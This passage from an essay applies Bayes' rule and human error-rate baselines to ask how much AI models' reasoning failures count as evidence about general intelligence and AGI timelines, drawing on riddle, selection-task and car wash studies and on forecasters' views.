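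Models have begun to supply such evidence. The foundation's paper mentions an automated system that found a new result in quantum physics in late 2025, and OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with settling long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. The skeptic's best response relies on the foundation's own claim that reasoning models can automate work in fields where they have enough knowledge and where something can check exactly whether an answer is right. Mathematics meets both conditions, but people have also made discoveries where neither held, by working out what to ask and what would count as an answer.

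ARC Prize says it is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation. Any such test will also need a human baseline, and if the participants are again members of the public with 90 minutes each, most will probably score close to zero.

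## What human failure rates imply about the distance to general AI

A model's failure on a test item is weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence if nearly everyone fails that item, and stronger evidence if nearly everyone passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this relationship exact.

### What one failure is worth

Suppose a solver either has general ability (*G*) or lacks it (*N*), and then fails an item (*F*). In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

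*P*(*N* | *F*) ÷ *P*(*G* | *F*) = [*P*(*N*) ÷ *P*(*G*)] × [*P*(*F* | *N*) ÷ *P*(*F* | *G*)].

The left-hand side is the odds against general ability after the failure, and the first bracket is the odds before it. A skeptic and an enthusiast will disagree about the odds before the failure, but both should multiply them by the second bracket, which is the failure rate on the item among solvers without general ability divided by the rate among solvers with it.

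Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that people have general intelligence, so the human error rate can serve as an estimate of *P*(*F* | *G*), the probability that a system with general ability fails. There is no comparable estimate of *P*(*F* | *N*), the probability that a system without general ability fails, because the two sides don't agree on which systems lack it. For illustration, we can assume that *P*(*F* | *N*) is 90%.

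About nine in ten people also fail the abstract version of the Wason selection task. The factor is therefore 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and a model's failure doesn't change the odds. Published success rates run from about 4% to 19%, which keeps the factor between 0.94 and 1.11.

People answered the altered riddles in *The Riddle Riddle* incorrectly 19.5% of the time. If a system without general ability would fail 90% of the time, it is about 4.6 times as likely to fail (0.9 ÷ 0.195) as a system that errs at the human rate. Someone who had put the chance of general ability at 50% would lower it to 18% after one such failure.

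Successes move the odds the other way, by *P*(success | *G*) ÷ *P*(success | *N*), but a list of embarrassing failures leaves them out. The table adds a question from *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, in which the company Opper told models that a car wash was 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Opper also put the question to 10,000 people through Rapidata, a platform for collecting human judgements, and 71.5% chose to drive. Only 5 of the 53 models matched or beat that rate.

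| Item | People who fail (%) | Factor against general ability, per failure | Factor for general ability, per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract selection task | about 90 | 1 | 1 |
| Car wash question | 28.5 | 3.2 | 7 |
| Altered riddles | 19.5 | 4.6 | 8 |

The kiwi problem is missing because nobody has measured how many people subtract the five small kiwis. A model's mistake would count against it by a factor of 18 if 5% of adults made the same mistake, but only by a factor of 3 if 30% did.

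### Why the factors don't simply multiply

When items are independent, the factors multiply. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about a third of the 30 altered riddles, or roughly 10, which gives odds of about 17,000 to 1 against general ability. But the average model in the study solved half, and 15 successes and 15 failures give odds of about 4,000 to 1 in favour, because each success shifts the odds more than each failure does.

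Neither number is credible. A solver with the human error rate would fail about six of the 30 riddles, and a solver that fails 90% of the time would fail 27. A model that fails 15 resembles neither, so the odds only reflect which match is less bad. If solvers without general ability failed only half the time, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 against the average model having it. The result depends on a failure rate that nobody has measured, and on the assumption that a solver either has general ability or lacks it. If general ability comes in degrees, measuring how far a model's error rate is from people's makes more sense than calculating odds.

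The riddles aren't independent either. Opus looked for a trick in most of the altered ones, so one habit probably caused most of its errors. By a standard formula, *n* answers with correlation *ρ* carry about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 30 riddles carry about as much information as three independent ones, and the odds against Opus shrink from 17,000 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. Repeating one question adds even less information. GPT-5 chose to drive in seven of ten attempts at the car wash question, which measures its consistency on that question but not how it would do on others.

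How an item got into the test also matters. If a skeptic tries a thousand questions and publishes the one a model gets wrong, that failure's factor is close to 1, because almost any solver would get at least one wrong. Psychologists have been just as selective with people. The selection task, for example, is famous because people fail it. One commenter on Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* suggests that people hardly notice the areas where human intelligence does badly. If so, the questions people think of asking will tend to suit people.

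The human error rate may be the wrong baseline. A generally intelligent machine that had memorized the famous riddles might fail the altered ones more often than people who had never heard them. If memorization doubled the error rate to 39%, the factor would fall from 4.6 to 2.3. If instead half of people's errors came from not trying, the error rate for a solver who tried would be just under 10% and the factor about 9.

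### Whose error rate to use

So far "people" has meant whoever took the test, but average adults, attentive adults, experts and groups with tools have very different error rates. The Warwick results on the selection task, in the table below, show how much it matters who is tested. They include no groups, but we can make a rough estimate. If five mathematics students, each with a 29% chance of choosing the right cards, worked together and always recognized the right answer once one of them found it, they would succeed 1 − 0.71⁵, or 82%, of the time. Real groups would probably do somewhat worse.

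Now suppose a model picks the right cards in 35% of its attempts.

| Who sets the bar | Success (%) | Factor against the model, per failure | A model that succeeds 35% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| History students | 8 | 1.0 | Above the bar |
| Mathematics students | 29 | 1.3 | Above the bar |
| Mathematics staff | 43 | 1.6 | Below the bar |
| Five mathematics students together (calculated) | 82 | 5.0 | Below the bar |

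The same wrong answer counts for nothing against the model in the top row and a good deal in the bottom one. But only the top row bears on whether the model has general intelligence. History students have general intelligence and still miss the right cards, so a model that misses them could have it too. Comparing the model with the staff or a group tests whether it reasons as well as they do, which is a fair question for anyone thinking of giving it their work.

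In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a sample between these extremes, a demographically representative group of adults who have finished secondary school. These adults would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. The tests would cover ten mental faculties, including reasoning, memory, attention and social cognition, and show where the machine falls in the human range on each.

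Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties is likely to struggle in some real situations. Most people are below the median on at least one. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the true share is higher, but it is surely a minority. The profile is useful for describing a machine's weaknesses, but most people would fail a test for general intelligence that required being above the median on everything.

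The sample could also be wider. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that "human level" often means the level of whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students. They want to measure a task's difficulty by the share of the world's population that would succeed at it, on a logarithmic scale. With a base of ten, a task is at level 1 if one person in ten can do it and at level 2 if one in a hundred can. No test has sampled the whole world, so they ask a language model to estimate the world's success rate from the results of the groups that were tested. When they checked these estimates against subgroups with known scores, their best method had small errors. However, this approach uses a language model to help set the standard for judging language models.

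*TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose and design experiments, and compares them with human experts. Its 24 human participants had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field. They then had the same computing budget, time limit and coding model (Claude Opus 4.8) as the AI systems, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the better attempt became the baseline.

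The better of two expert attempts is a higher bar than a typical expert's attempt. A system exactly as good as a third expert from the same pool would beat both on only about one task in three, so a system can fall short of this baseline most of the time and still be as good as an expert.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets an even higher bar. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. Under that definition, a machine's failures would count against it however often ordinary adults fail, because ordinary adults don't meet the definition either.

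### A gap now and a distance in time

Even if the evidence showed that today's models lack general ability, their failures would be weak evidence of how far off general AI is. We would expect models to fail some altered problems today whether general AI were four years away or thirty. If the chance of seeing the current failures were 80% in the first case and 90% in the second, they would favour the longer wait by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. These numbers are invented, but any reasonable pair would be similarly close together.

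How quickly a type of failure disappears is better evidence of the distance to general AI than one model's failure rate, because rapid improvement is more likely if general AI is near. The altered riddles allow a small comparison between model generations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 53% of them, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed 14%, which is fewer than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result alone would have suggested a large gap, which the newer model closed. OpenAI's models did not improve, with GPT-4.1 failing 54% and GPT-5.4 failing 57%.

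Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and other comparisons are just as mixed. A commenter on Sotala's post played chess against three OpenAI models in 2025. The older GPT-4o made 24 fairly good moves before it lost track of the pieces. The newer reasoning models blundered into checkmate, o4-mini within six moves and o3 after 16. These were single games, but they show that a newer model can be worse at something.

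A useful measure would test several generations of models on one class of problems, with people tested once for comparison. It would still have to address the skeptic's best objection, that developers can fix a model's answers to specific examples without fixing the underlying weakness. Sotala discounted later success on his own examples for this reason, although he called the original failures strong evidence that current methods need breakthroughs.

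Sotala can consistently treat failure on the exact examples he published as evidence against general ability and still dismiss later success on them. Under Bayes' rule, if failing an item counts against general ability, passing it under the same conditions must count in favour. But publication changes the conditions. Once a company can train on an item, a system without general ability will pass it too, so *P*(success | *N*) rises towards 1 and success is almost no evidence of general ability. Sotala could not consistently dismiss success on new problems of the same kind that no developer had seen.

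A commenter on the same post had looked for the strongest challenges to the models' generality and found that four months later the models did dramatically better on them. He concluded that tests should generate new questions each time. Researchers could then compare, across generations of models, how fast errors fall on a known class of problems and how long a determined critic takes to find a new class that most people pass and the model fails. If known weaknesses vanished within months but critics went on finding new ones just as easily, the skeptic would be right that something general was missing. If the search took longer with each generation, the patching explanation would become hard to defend. Marcus's offer to find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4 was close to such a measurement, but it would need to be repeated on each new model, with a group of people answering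 the same questions.

### What forecasters make of the failures

In 2025, Sotala concluded that predictions of superhuman AI within a few years from improved language models did not seem plausible. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* also argues for slightly longer timelines. AI companies patch gaps in their models by paying doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers for the specific skills they want. The essay argues that this suggests the models "still lack the critical core of learning" that AGI needs. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since people also need years of worked examples from experts before they can practise medicine.

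NDTV reported from a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that Hassabis named three weaknesses of current systems: they stop learning after training, plan poorly over long periods, and are inconsistent. To illustrate the inconsistency, he pointed to altered problems, saying that models can win gold medals in mathematics and still make simple errors when a question is phrased differently. He argued that a truly general intelligence would not be so uneven.

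His estimate of the time remaining shortened while that complaint stayed the same. In Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis says calling AI PhD Intelligences is ‘Nonsense’*, he put AGI five to ten years away and cited missing abilities such as continual learning. By May 2026, he thought it could arrive within four years or sooner (Axios, 2026). These views are consistent because the complaint is about what models lack now and the estimate is about how soon they will get it.

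Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, bases his doubts on a different kind of failure. According to Fortune, he told an audience at Davos that language models have succeeded "because language is easy", and that systems able to pass the bar exam still don't deal with the physical world. If he is right, even a perfect score on every altered word problem would be weak evidence of how close we are to general AI.

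Forecasters' opinions have followed recent progress more than any single failure. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recalls that its host Rob Wiblin made a video on why many experts' timelines were longer than a year earlier, but opinion was already reversing by the time he published it. The piece gives several reasons for the reversal, including that models could now complete software tasks that take a professional a full day and were making breakthroughs in well-known mathematical puzzles. Experts who revise their estimates this quickly in both directions may be overreacting to the latest results.

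Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is a better-documented case, because the forecaster wrote down her predictions in January and scored them about five months early. By early March, her estimate of the length of software tasks that models could complete already looked too low. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of new theorems, she decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but when she checked, the outcome was more ambiguous than she had thought.
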